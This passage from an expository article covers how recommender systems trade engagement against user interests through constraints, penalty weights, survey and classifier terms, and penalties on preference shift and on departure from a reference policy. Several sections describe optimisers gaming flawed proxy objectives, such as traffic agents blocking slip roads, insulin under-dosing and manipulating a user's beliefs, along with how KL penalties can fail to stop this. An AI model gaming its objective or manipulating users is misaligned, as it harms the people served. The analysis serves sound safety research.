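This example applies the rule to A, B and C with a cap of 4 and η = 0.06, starting at λ = 0. The app first shows A, whose damage of 8 is 4 above the cap, so λ rises by 0.06 × 4 = 0.24. The app still shows A at 0.24, and λ rises to 0.48. The app then shows B, whose damage is 1 below the cap, so λ falls by 0.06 at each step, first to 0.42 and then to 0.36. At 0.36 the app shows A again, and λ rises to 0.60. From then on, the app repeatedly shows B four times, while λ falls back to 0.36, and then A once, so it shows A exactly 20 per cent of the time.

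λ never settles, though, and no single value in the cycle gives the right feed. If an engineer stopped the updates when λ was 0.36 and launched that version, users would see nothing but A and suffer twice the permitted damage. Stopping at 0.42 would give them nothing but B, which is safe but wastes engagement.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that this is a general problem. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a place between them. No fixed set of weights can ensure that it learns to do this. Under fairly standard assumptions, however, an agent that keeps updating its weights while it operates will meet its limits on average in the long run. It will also come within ηB²/2 of the best possible result, where B is the largest possible gap between a measured quantity and its limit. The researchers therefore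 make the current weights an input to the policy. The policy learns in training how to act at any weights, and it keeps receiving updated weights after launch.

A cap that is met only in the long run can still leave users harmed. If each step in the example lasted a week, the man in bed would get a week of cliffhangers after every four quieter weeks. The average would meet the cap, but he might still lose his job.

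### Short-video experiments

The best-documented live tests of these ideas come from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation*, Cai, Zhan and colleagues (2022) treated each visit, from opening the app to leaving it, as a sequence of choices. At each step the system picks one video and observes how long the user watches and whether they share it, download it or comment on it. They aimed to maximise total watch time while keeping the other responses at reasonable levels.

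The main difficulty was that every view produces a watch time, while dozens of views may pass without a share. When a single model predicts a weighted sum of these responses, the frequent signal drowns out the rare one. The researchers therefore trained the system in two stages. First they trained policies that aimed only at the rarer responses. Then they trained a policy for watch time and limited how far its choices could stray from those of the first-stage policies. With one first-stage policy, π₂, the ideal second-stage policy is

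π*(video) ∝ π₂(video) × exp(A/λ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and A is the video's predicted advantage in watch time over the policy's usual choice. Suppose π₂ picks one video 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, and the second video's watch-time advantage is greater by 1. With λ = 10, the final policy shows the second video 22 per cent of the time, close to π₂'s 20 per cent. That share rises to 40 per cent with λ = 1 and 65 per cent with λ = 0.5.

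For the live test, the company kept 80 per cent of users on its existing ranking model and gave each of four new systems to 5 per cent. The systems trained for a couple of days and then ran unchanged for a one-day test. Compared with the existing model, the results were:

| System | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for a weighted sum | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
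| Separate models, weighted sum | +0.283% | −1.075% | −0.519% | −0.773% |
| Interactions only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Two-stage system | +0.336% | +3.324% | +1.785% | −0.618% |

The two-stage system gained the most watch time and kept about two-thirds of the extra shares that the interactions-only system had gained. *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) reported a slightly larger gain in watch time for it, 0.379 per cent, and similar figures for the other responses. Two of the comparison rows match the 2022 figures exactly, so both sets of results probably come from the same test. The company put the method into full production.

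These systems were less constrained than their name suggests. In the second row of the table, the researchers kept λ fixed because they found it hard in practice to specify the level each response had to reach, and λ can't be updated without that level. Their own method also used preset values. Commenting fell under all four systems, and there was no stated limit for judging whether the fall was acceptable.

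Shares, downloads and comments are also forms of engagement, and a video that makes people furious may get many of them. The tests show that a company can train a recommender at scale to trade one measured quantity against another, but they don't show whether users slept better or felt less angry.

One offline experiment in the 2023 paper measured something closer to a user interest. Cai and colleagues used KuaiRand, a public dataset of about 68 million video views, in which users marked the video with "hate" in only 0.048 per cent of views. They used these records to estimate what different policies would have achieved. Compared with a policy that copied the recommendations in the data, one trained on a weighted sum increased watch time by 1.7 per cent and "hate" by 28 per cent. The two-stage policy increased watch time by 2.2 per cent and reduced "hate" by 19 per cent. A designer who simply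 adds a penalty for a rare harm may therefore get more of that harm, because the penalty has so little effect on training. A third policy, which aimed to balance all the responses without putting watch time first, reduced "hate" by 57 per cent but also reduced watch time by 7.4 per cent.

### What happened as λ varied

In theory, raising λ can never increase the quantity it penalises. Let π₁ be the best policy at a low price λ₁ and π₂ the best at a higher price λ₂. Each does at least as well as the other at its own price, and adding those two inequalities gives

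(λ₂ − λ₁)(R(π₁) − R(π₂)) ≥ 0

so the damage at the higher price is no greater than at the lower one. In the 2022 study, offline tests on hotel reviews roughly fitted this pattern. As λ rose from 0.00000001 to 10,000, the system gave up some freedom to pursue overall ratings, and most of the secondary scores, such as service and cleanliness, improved.

The short-video data from 2023 fit this pattern less closely. Cai and colleagues tried five values of λ from 0.00001 to 0.1. Watch time fell as λ rose, as they expected, but interactions were best at 0.0001 and worse on either side. They attributed this to very strong constraints interfering with learning. Another possible reason is that their λ penalises distance from the first-stage policies rather than a shortage of interactions. A policy that stays close to four others, each trained for a different response, may not perform very well on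 any of those responses.

A designer can't assume that a higher weight means more protection, because the proof holds only if training finds the best policy and R measures what the designer cares about. Platforms should measure the harm to users at several weights before choosing one, rather than discover after launch that protection has decreased.

When the penalised quantity is simple to count, the weight can behave as the theory predicts. *Generative Optimization for Incentivized Advertising with Global Level Constraints* (2026) studies a system that decides how large an incentive to offer users to engage with advertisements. Its λ term protects the company's budget rather than users' interests. As λ rose, the average cost of the incentives and the average revenue both fell steadily on test data, and the engineers could change λ without retraining the model.

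### Deployed successors

Kuaishou has since moved from fixed weights to weights that adjust automatically. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an advertising system that makes personalised videos instead of choosing from existing ones. The system maximises clicks, purchases and similar feedback, and it penalises any video whose quality or fit with the user's predicted interests falls below a threshold. The penalty applies to each video's own shortfall, so an excellent video can't make up for a poor one. To avoid the kind of overshooting in the example with A and B, the system adjusts λ with a PID controller, a method also used in thermostats and cruise control. The controller responds to the current error, its accumulated total and how fast it is changing.

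Cheng and colleagues also deal with the units problem. They rescale the signals before combining them, and they set each threshold a chosen number of standard deviations above the average score of an earlier version of the model. The number is 1.1 for the part of the system that makes the videos. An engineer can understand such a threshold without knowing the scale of the quality score. However, the threshold is relative to the earlier model, so if that model was very poor, a video that meets the threshold may still be bad. The company reported the live result in advertising revenue, which rose by up to 1.87 per cent over its previous generative recommender.

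Spotify adjusts λ while it builds a single playlist. In *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems*, Moor, Kretschman and colleagues (2026) add a bonus of λ to tracks from a designated group, which must reach a target share of the playlist. Suppose 3 tracks out of 10 must come from the group and the step size is 1. Each track from outside the group then multiplies λ by about 1.35, and each track from within it multiplies λ by about 0.5. The bonus therefore shrinks as the playlist gets ahead of its target, whereas a fixed weight would give the same bonus in the last slot as in the first, even if the playlist had already met the target.

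Spotify tested the method on about a million users in more than 150 countries. The designated tracks' share of streams rose by 5.44 per cent, compared with 3.60 per cent under fixed weights, with no loss of listening time. Users skipped 0.16 per cent more tracks than with the ordinary recommender, compared with 0.42 per cent more under fixed weights. Moor and colleagues don't say what the designated tracks were, saying the information is sensitive. The method would work equally well whether users had asked to hear the music more often or Spotify wanted them to hear it.

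## Choosing and measuring the interest to protect

Spotify's method promotes whatever tracks the company designates, and the other methods work the same way regardless of what R measures. The mathematics therefore does not determine which interest to protect. The main candidates are avoiding harmful exposure, satisfaction on reflection, control over one's time, control over one's feed, and variety. Each needs its own data, and some are much easier to measure than others.

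### Harmful exposure

Users have an interest in not seeing things that are likely to hurt them, such as videos that encourage self-harm. A simple term adds up the expected harm of the items shown:

R = Σ P(item i harms the user) × severity of the harm

Platforms usually estimate the probability with a content classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to recognise, for instance, violent or sexual videos. A classifier can score a video before anyone has watched it, which a survey can't do.

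Most of the videos a harm classifier flags may be harmless, because harmful ones are rare. If 500 of 100,000 videos are harmful, a classifier that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest will flag 450 harmful videos and 1,990 harmless ones. Some harmless videos are also more likely to be flagged than others. A video by someone recovering from anorexia shares many words and images with one that promotes it, so the regularisation term may hide the recovery video from the people it would help most. Scaling the penalty by the probability that a video is harmful reduces the effect of these mistakes. A flagged video in this example has an 18 per cent chance of being harmful, so it should carry 18 per cent of the full penalty.

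The sum also misses harm that builds up, as with the stream of diet videos. In November 2026 the EU told TikTok to change its feed over this kind of problem, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). Another term could count the diet videos among the last 50 shown and penalise only the excess over some tolerated number. If the designer tolerates three, a user who has seen five adds 2 to R. But this term doesn't protect someone whom a single video would hurt, so a designer may need both the sum and this term.

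### Satisfaction on reflection

People also want to spend their attention on things they will later be glad they watched. Clicks measure this badly. In Facebook's *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (2015), the company described hoaxes that drew many reshares and comments, although users told it that they would rather see other posts. A term for this interest is

R = Σ P(the user would say that item i was not worth the time)

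The data come from surveys. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes how TikTok places them in the feed. One survey asks whether the user liked a recent video. Another asks whether a video is suitable for TikTok, and anyone who answers "no" or "only for 18+" picks a reason, such as hateful, violent or sexually suggestive. Engineers train a model on the answers to predict how any user would answer about any video. They add its predictions to the ranking score, with a coefficient for each answer, as in X's formula. With a negative coefficient, the prediction for an unwelcome answer acts as a regularisation term. After TikTok launched this system, dislikes fell by 2.57 per cent and reports by 1.75 per cent.

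The interest that the term protects depends on how the question put to users is worded. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three questions on a large social media platform, with between 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each: whether a video was worth the user's time, how well it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return for more posts like it. Answers about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with answers about time and 0.58 with answers about interests. For videos on learning or DIY, they correlated more strongly with answers about time (0.69 against 0.55), while for videos on celebrities or fashion, they correlated more strongly with answers about interests (0.65 against 0.51).

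The researchers, who work at Meta, favour the question about returning because it best predicts who will come back the next day. Getting people to come back is mainly in the platform's interest. A user who can't stop watching may truthfully answer that she is "very likely" to return.

All three questions appeared straight after the video, while the user was still feeling its emotional effect. This avoids memory errors but gives people little time to reflect. A question the next morning would better measure the interest the term is supposed to protect. It could also cover the whole evening, since a user may find each of forty one-minute videos worth watching and still regret spending forty minutes on them.

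Surveys reach few people, so a model has to predict most of the answers. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (Meta, 2026) reports thousands of survey answers a day and a test of the resulting model on more than 10 million users. When the model predicted that a video matched a user's interests, the user agreed 63.2 per cent of the time. It found 66.1 per cent of the videos that did match. The older rule of thumb scored 48.3 and 45.4 per cent on the same two measures. The new model is clearly better, but more than a third of its positive predictions are still wrong. Meta uses it to give videos a modest boost or demotion, and this error rate would do far more damage if the model decided which videos people could see at all.

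The people who answer aren't typical, either. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, an older Google study, found that response rates rise with satisfaction. Suppose a platform shows a survey to 1,000 keen users and 1,000 reluctant ones:

| | Keen users | Reluctant users |
|---|---|---|
| Would object to the video | 10% | 30% |
| Answer the survey | 20% | 5% |
| Answers received | 200 | 50 |
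| Objections received | 20 | 15 |

Of the 250 users who answered, 35 objected, or 14 per cent, but the true rate is 20 per cent. Yu and colleagues correct for this with inverse propensity weighting. A second model predicts how likely each user is to answer, and each answer is weighted by 1 divided by that probability. A keen user's answer stands for 5 people and a reluctant user's for 20, which gives 400 objections out of 2,000 and recovers the true rate.

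The correction counts each reluctant user's answer four times as much as a keen user's, so a few careless answers can swing the result. It also assumes that people who answer feel much the same as similar people who don't. If the most upset viewers close the app when the survey appears, weighting can't recover what they would have said.

### Control over one's time

Users control their time if they can stop when they meant to. If T is the time at which someone stops and T* is the time they chose, a suitable term is

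R = average of max(0, T − T*)

T* is the bedtime a user enters in the app's settings. Someone who chooses midnight and watches until 12:40 adds 40 minutes to the term, while stopping early subtracts nothing. This explicit control is more direct than a classifier or a model trained on survey answers, since the platform doesn't have to infer the user's wish, but it covers only people who open the settings. The term also misses someone who never stays up late but opens the app sixty times a day and can't finish a page of a book.

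Platforms could instead look for behaviour that suggests users have lost control. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission thought TikTok had disregarded important indicators of compulsive use, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The journalist Tom Quinn lists two of them: the time minors spend scrolling at night, and how often users open the app.

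The evidence behind such indicators is contested. *Addictive online design* (2026), a review by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, covers the features that hold people's attention, the psychological mechanisms that make them work, and the problematic use that might result. It also describes gaps in the evidence and points of debate. The day after it appeared, the technology think tank ITIF (2026) published a statement opposing the EU's plans to regulate addictive design. Patrick Grady, its head of European tech, pointed out that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that a definition based on "excessive" use might cover books and television.

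Estimates of the problem vary widely with how it is defined. Wiesboeck, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite a World Health Organization report in which 11 per cent of adolescents reported problematic use. In the European Commission's *Child safety online* (2026), nine out of ten adolescents reported at least one negative symptom linked to screens, under a definition broad enough to include tired eyes. Both figures are self-reported, and neither is enough to establish that a feed's ranking caused the problems.

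Grady is right that long hours prove very little, but using a term based on T − T* doesn't require a diagnosis, because it counts only the minutes that users had decided to spend on something else. Novels can also keep people up late, but unlike recommender systems, they don't change in response to what kept each reader awake.

The term does not protect a 14-year-old who says that scrolling at one in the morning is fine. She has set no bedtime, so R is zero however late she stays up. Her view deserves some weight (she may be on school holidays), but one in the morning, while she is watching a video, is a bad time to ask for it. The app could ask her on a Sunday afternoon what she wants on school nights. If she still says that any hour is fine, the case for overruling her is stronger than it is for the man in bed, because she has less experience of the effects of lost sleep. A reasonable compromise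 would be a default bedtime that she and a parent could change during the day but not at night.

### The power to steer one's own feed

Users can steer a feed if it follows what they ask for and keeps following it. If v measures how well an item satisfies a request, from 0 to 1, the term is

R = Σ (1 − v(user, item, request))

Existing controls serve this interest poorly. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that people rarely use buttons such as "See less often", and that the buttons often don't work.

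*You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) gives a case that such buttons handle badly. A friend is having tests for a serious illness, and for two weeks you read and watch everything about it. The results are reassuring and you lose interest, but the feed keeps showing you content about the illness. The recommender has treated your attention as a lasting wish to see such content. Resetting the whole feed would also discard what it has learned about your other interests. You need a way to withdraw one interest and have it stay withdrawn.

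A sentence can express that better than a button can. Since October 2026 Facebook has let users describe in their own words what they want, although Meta combines these requests with its existing signals. CTRL-Rec shows one way to turn a sentence into a number. Carroll and colleagues built it for films, as follows:

1. A language model reads the film ratings of real users and writes requests that such people might make. Some are for one evening, such as wanting something short. Others are standing rules, or comparisons with a film the user already likes.
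2. Another language model judges how well a film fits a request, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers don't simply take its answer. They take the probability it assigns to each number and calculate the average, so a model that is 60 per cent on 4 and 40 per cent on 5 gives a rating of 4.4. They collected 220,000 training examples this way.
3. Two smaller models learn to reproduce these ratings. One turns the user and the request into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for the film. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results gives v. With a request of (0.9, 0.1) and a film of (0.8, 0.3), v is 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75.
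4. When a user types a request, the system computes one new list and compares it with the stored lists for all the films. It then ranks the films by their engagement score plus w × v.

Adding w × v ranks the films in the same order as subtracting w × (1 − v), so it is a regularisation term with weight w.

The third step makes the method practical by avoiding a separate query to the large model for every item. Carroll and colleagues estimate that this is at least 100 million times more efficient with 10 million items and 1,000 requests at once. A request can therefore influence candidate generation as well as ranking. This matters in the illness case, where reordering a batch of mostly illness videos would achieve very little.

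In the experiments, the researchers ranked the films separately by engagement and by v, then combined the two ranks because this worked better than combining the raw scores. They set w at 0.995 for the user study. If the two weights added up to 1, one place on the request list counted as much as 199 places on the engagement list. This weighting is less extreme than it seems, because 199 places is a small difference in a ranking of about 87,000 films.

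The study had 19 participants, all users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films. Each spent eight minutes looking for films with filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes with the same filters plus CTRL-Rec. The first five measures below are ratings out of 7:

| Measure | Filters only | With CTRL-Rec |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to control | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Able to express preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 |
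| Satisfied with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort required | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Value of the filters | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| Films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |
| Films already watched | 15% | 5% |

All the differences were statistically significant except those in effort and in films marked "Interested". One participant used the method to be vague on purpose, explaining that "I don't want to just be given exactly what I want".

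These results are good evidence that film enthusiasts like being able to describe what they want, but much weaker evidence that CTRL-Rec doesn't reduce engagement. A study of 19 people could easily miss a moderate fall, and pressing "Interested" is not the same as watching a film. Participants also knew which version was new, and nobody checked whether they would still write requests a month later. The language models' training data probably covered most of the films, but it won't cover newly uploaded videos.

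A written request is more immediate than a survey and covers whatever the user cares about. Unlike a classifier, the language model needs no fixed list of categories. But v is a model's guess about what a user would think. If the model misinterprets "something gentle", it will misrank every film for that request.

### Variety

No single item can have variety, so a term for it has to look at the whole feed. If s is the share of the feed that each topic takes up, a simple choice is

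R = Σ s²

The sum of the squared topic shares measures how concentrated a feed is. A feed with eight football videos and two cooking videos scores 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, while one with two videos on each of five topics scores 0.2. The platform can calculate this from topic labels during re-ranking, without asking users anything.

This measure is easy to compute, but a feed can score well on it and still be bad. Videos on five different topics may all be angry rants, and a user who came for chess gains little from eight videos about other things. R depends only on the labels, so a designer who cares about political viewpoints must label viewpoints, which is harder and more disputed than telling football from cooking.

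One remedy is to let users say how much variety they want. CTRL-Rec can't do this yet because it scores items one at a time. Carroll and colleagues leave requests such as "half X, half Y" to future work. A regularisation term for that request could add up how far each share is from one half. A feed with 80 per cent X and 20 per cent Y would get a penalty of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and an even split would get a penalty of zero.

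### Which interests need a fixed limit

Trading an interest against engagement makes sense if the user who loses something also gets something in return, and if the loss is small enough to make up later. Variety and satisfaction with single items usually meet both conditions. A slightly repetitive feed may be acceptable if it contains videos the user loves, and an unsatisfying video may waste only a minute. A penalty is also suitable because the data are poor, and a wrong prediction only moves an item down a few places instead of removing it.

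Explicit instructions are different. Someone who pauses illness videos for a month has already decided that they aren't worth watching, but a penalty would still let the system show one if it were gripping enough. Trattner argues that a pause should last for its stated time unless the user changes it, while a request to "show less" can remain adaptive. That makes a pause a constraint and "show less" a penalty. The man's midnight bedtime should probably be a constraint too, if he asked the app to stop rather than slow down.

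Serious harm also calls for a limit, but the designer has to apply it to an uncertain prediction. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* applies this kind of limit to travel recommendations. Its recommender suggests a trip only if the benefit has at least a set probability of covering the cost of travel. If no trip qualifies, it suggests either nothing or a safer choice, such as somewhere closer. A video app could similarly withhold any video with more than, say, a 1 per cent chance of seriously harming the user.

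Such a limit makes the classifier's mistakes more serious. In the earlier example, withholding every flagged video would block 450 harmful videos, but also 1,990 harmless ones, however much people wanted to watch them. That may be acceptable if the harm is a suicide attempt, but it would be unreasonable if the harm were as minor as hearing a bad joke.

Requests are hardest to handle when they set one interest against another. A user might type that he wants videos proving that the moon landings were faked. CTRL-Rec would rank them high, and in a survey he would probably call them worth his time. If they do him no harm, the recommender should mostly follow his request, perhaps with a small penalty for lack of variety. Whether the feed gave him this taste is a separate question, about preference shift.

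If a user with diabetes asks for videos that argue against insulin, the limit on recommending them should hold despite the request. The user presumably wants to be healthy, and is asking for the videos because of a mistaken belief about what they will do. The right treatment is less clear for videos that blame an ethnic group for spreading disease, because they may never hurt the user. They endanger other people, and a term for the user's own interests doesn't count that harm. A designer who wants to limit such videos needs a separate term for harm to others.

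## Measuring departures from a reference behaviour

A user who asks for videos claiming the moon landings were faked may always have had that interest, or the feed may have created it. The user's clicks look the same either way. To penalise only the second case, a designer would seem to need a list of the tastes people ought to have. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls writing such a list an unenviable task.

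The alternative is to choose a reference behaviour, which is a feed, a policy or a course of events that the designer finds acceptable. R then measures how far the recommender departs from it. The designer has to recognise something acceptable but doesn't have to define what is best. But a bad reference gives bad protection, however well R measures the distance from it.

### Why changing a user can pay

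A preference shift is a change in what a user wants, caused by what the recommender showed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy videos. He values the first one he sees at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he values each later one at +100. After three videos the total is +100. A system that maximises his reactions over three or more steps will therefore convert him, even though he initially wanted never to see such a video.

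A system that plans only one step ahead would not manipulate Bob, but it will choose clickbait, which brings an immediate reward and reduces the user's trust later. A system that plans further ahead may avoid clickbait. Changing how far ahead the system plans therefore doesn't reliably prevent harmful influence.

### Predicting what a new feed would do to people

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed that companies predict how a new policy would shift users' preferences before launching it. The paper represents a user's preferences at step t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and the item the user picks as another list, xₜ. Engagement is the dot product of the two lists, xₜ·uₜ, and CTRL-Rec's v is calculated the same way. Nobody can observe uₜ, so a model has to infer it from the user's choices.

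The researchers train a transformer on records of what users saw and what they picked. It uses a user's history to estimate what they will want next. A fixed formula then turns those preferences into predicted choices, giving items that match better a higher chance of being picked. When the predicted choices differ from the real ones, training corrects the estimated preferences. The formula is an assumption, and the researchers argue that recovering preferences from choices would be too difficult without one. In their tests, a somewhat inaccurate formula did little damage.

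Engineers can forecast the effect of a new policy before any real user sees it by having it recommend items to a model of the user. The model simulates the user's choice, adds it to the history and updates its estimate of the user's preferences. Repeating this many times shows how the policy would change those preferences. Engineers can also train a new recommender in the same simulation.

### Safe shifts and the distance from them

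Predicting what people will want doesn't show whether the change in their preferences is bad. Carroll and colleagues therefore define "safe shifts" as courses of preference change that the designer trusts not to be especially harmful. They try two. In the first, the user keeps their initial preferences. In the second, which they call natural preference shifts, the user's preferences change as they would under a random feed. Ideally, they would use the changes of someone who could see the whole catalogue and choose freely, but a random feed is a rough substitute because nobody is steering it.

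The distance from a safe shift is the engagement the chosen items get from the user as he now is, minus the engagement they would get from the user as he would have been under the safe shift:

D = Σₜ average of (xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·sₜ)

Here sₜ is the user's preferences at step t under the safe shift. Suppose a user's interests in cooking and conspiracies start at (0.8, 0.2), and a month of recommendations moves them to (0.3, 0.9). A conspiracy video, (0, 1), now gets engagement of 0.9. It would have got 0.2 under the user's initial preferences, so it adds 0.7 to D. If a random feed would have moved the preferences to (0.7, 0.3), the video would have got 0.3, so it adds 0.6 to the distance from the natural shift.

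Unlike an ordinary distance, D can be negative. A cooking video, (1, 0), adds 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 to the distance from the user's initial preferences. A feed can therefore change a user's tastes without penalty if it keeps showing him things he would have liked before. D measures how much the recommender gains from the change, which is reasonable to penalise, but not how much the user has changed.

The recommender maximises E − λ₁D₁ − λ₂D₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights for the two safe shifts. If both weights are one third, this equals the average of three scores for the same items, judged by the user's current preferences, their initial preferences and the preferences a random feed would have produced. Carroll and colleagues gave the three scores equal weight in training.

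### The simulated test

The researchers tested the method on simulated users because they needed to know users' true preferences to check the results. Each user's taste was a point on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Tastes drifted towards those that the user expected the feed to satisfy more easily. Users with tastes around 80 and 270 degrees also chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage, so a recommender could gain by moving users there. The model learned from 7,500 histories of ten steps each.

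For the main comparison, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. A long-term recommender maximised its score over the whole sequence, and a short-sighted one only over the next step. These are the average scores over 1,000 sequences:

| Items judged by | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Short-sighted, with penalty | Long-term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
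| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The total is the sum of the three rows above it, apart from small rounding differences. Without a penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement, 7.49, by changing people's tastes to ones they would previously have found worthless. The penalty reduced its engagement by 30 per cent, to 5.28, and raised the total from 6.33 to 16.05.

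The rise in the total is less impressive than it looks, because only the penalised recommender was trained on that total. The three rows are more informative, but readers have to decide how much weight to give each. If the second and third rows each get less than about 19 per cent of the first row's weight, the unpenalised recommender scores higher, so someone who thinks only a person's present wishes matter would prefer it.

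A company would have to train its recommender on a learned model of its users instead of on the users themselves. When Carroll and colleagues did this and tested the results on simulated users, the penalised recommender scored 15.52 in total and the unpenalised one 3.36. The learned model's estimate for the unpenalised recommender was 7.17, more than twice the true figure. The model still ranked the two correctly, but a designer who used its estimates to decide whether the unpenalised recommender was safe enough to launch would have been far too optimistic.

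The experiment shows that the method can work in a simulation that the researchers designed to strongly reward a recommender for manipulating people. It can't show how often real recommenders manipulate people, or whether the model would work for people whose tastes change because of a divorce or a book they read.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

The reference can also be a policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains why staying near a reference policy limits the damage from a flawed objective. Designers usually choose a proxy objective because it correlates with what they want under ordinary behaviour. For example, in a traffic simulator, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times as long as all the cars drive as humans do. But a system trained to maximise average speed made its cars block the motorway's slip roads, so traffic on the motorway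 flowed freely while the drivers behind the blockage waited indefinitely.

The correlation failed because the system had found situations that hardly ever occur in human driving. Clicks could fail in the same way. They may track satisfaction well under last year's feed and badly under a new one that has discovered cliffhangers. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

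where r is the correlation between the proxy and the true goal under the reference policy, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy departs from it. Both gains are relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.4 and χ² of 0.25, the true gain is at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.125. If the policy departs further, so that χ² is 1 and the proxy gain 0.5, the formula gives −0.125, and users may be worse off than before. The result also requires that the new policy never enters a situation that the reference policy never enters.

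### Comparing actions and comparing situations

An engineer can compare two policies by what they do in each situation or by the situations they lead to. Suppose a man watching videos in bed stops as soon as the app shows him something calm. The reference policy does this in 10 per cent of slots, so he watches ten videos on average. A new policy does it in 5 per cent of slots, so he watches twenty on average, and the chance that he gets through thirty without a calm one rises from 4 to 21 per cent. Because the policies differ very little in any one slot, a penalty on the difference in their actions would be tiny, while a penalty on the difference in how often he reaches thirty videos would be larger.

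Laidlaw and colleagues call the second kind of comparison occupancy-based. They compared the two in simulators where a system had a flawed objective but they could also measure the true goal. The scores below are for the true goal, in each simulator's own units, and higher is better:

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | KL on situations and actions | Chi-squared on situations and actions |
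|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic rules | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin doses | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

The difference is clearest in the insulin example. The flawed objective prioritised saving money, so the system gave slightly less insulin each time. Its actions stayed close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range. Penalising departures in the situations the system reached brought a large improvement on the reference policy, while penalising departures in its actions brought none.

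These are good results for the method, but each figure is for the penalty weight that did best on the true goal. Designers who use a proxy because they can't measure the true goal couldn't choose the weight this way. None of the simulators was a recommender. Comparing situations is also harder, because engineers have to train another network to tell the two policies' situations apart and use its outputs to estimate the distance.

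### KL and chi-squared penalties

KL divergence and chi-squared divergence both compare how often two policies do each thing. If π(i) is the share of slots that the new policy gives to item i, and ρ(i) is the share under the reference policy, then

KL = Σ π(i) × log(π(i)/ρ(i))

χ² = Σ π(i)²/ρ(i) − 1

Both are zero when the policies are identical. KL grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares, while chi-squared grows with the ratio itself. Suppose a new policy shows one video in 20 per cent of slots. The penalties then depend on how rare the video was before:

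| Share under the reference policy | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.43 | 3.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.34 | 400 |

Making the video a hundred times rarer in the reference triples the KL penalty and multiplies the chi-squared penalty by about 110. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) gives the general rule that, under a fixed limit on the divergence, an item with a tiny reference share δ can rise to roughly √δ with chi-squared and roughly 1/log(1/δ) with KL. If the limit is 1, a video with a reference share of one in a million can reach about one slot in 1,000 under chi-squared and nearly one in 10 under KL.

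Being strict about rare items is useful if the objective goes wrong on those items, but rare items are not necessarily harmful. *MONA* (2025), a paper on preventing systems from exploiting flawed objectives, makes this criticism of KL penalties and adds that the right penalty strength is hard to judge. The same criticism applies to chi-squared penalties. A lute lesson may be as rare in the reference feed as a video promoting anorexia, and both penalties would then discourage a sudden increase in lute lessons as strongly as one in anorexia videos, even if the user has just bought a lute.

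### When the penalties fail

A KL penalty can be almost useless if the objective sometimes makes enormous errors. Suppose most videos score about 10, but one that the reference feed shows once in a million slots scores 10,000 by mistake. Showing it once in 1,000 slots doubles the average score, yet the KL divergence is only 0.006. The chi-squared divergence is about 1. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are not rare enough, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL penalty and be no better than the reference. Comparing the situations that policies reach, instead of their actions, doesn't fix this. The KL penalty does work if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value.

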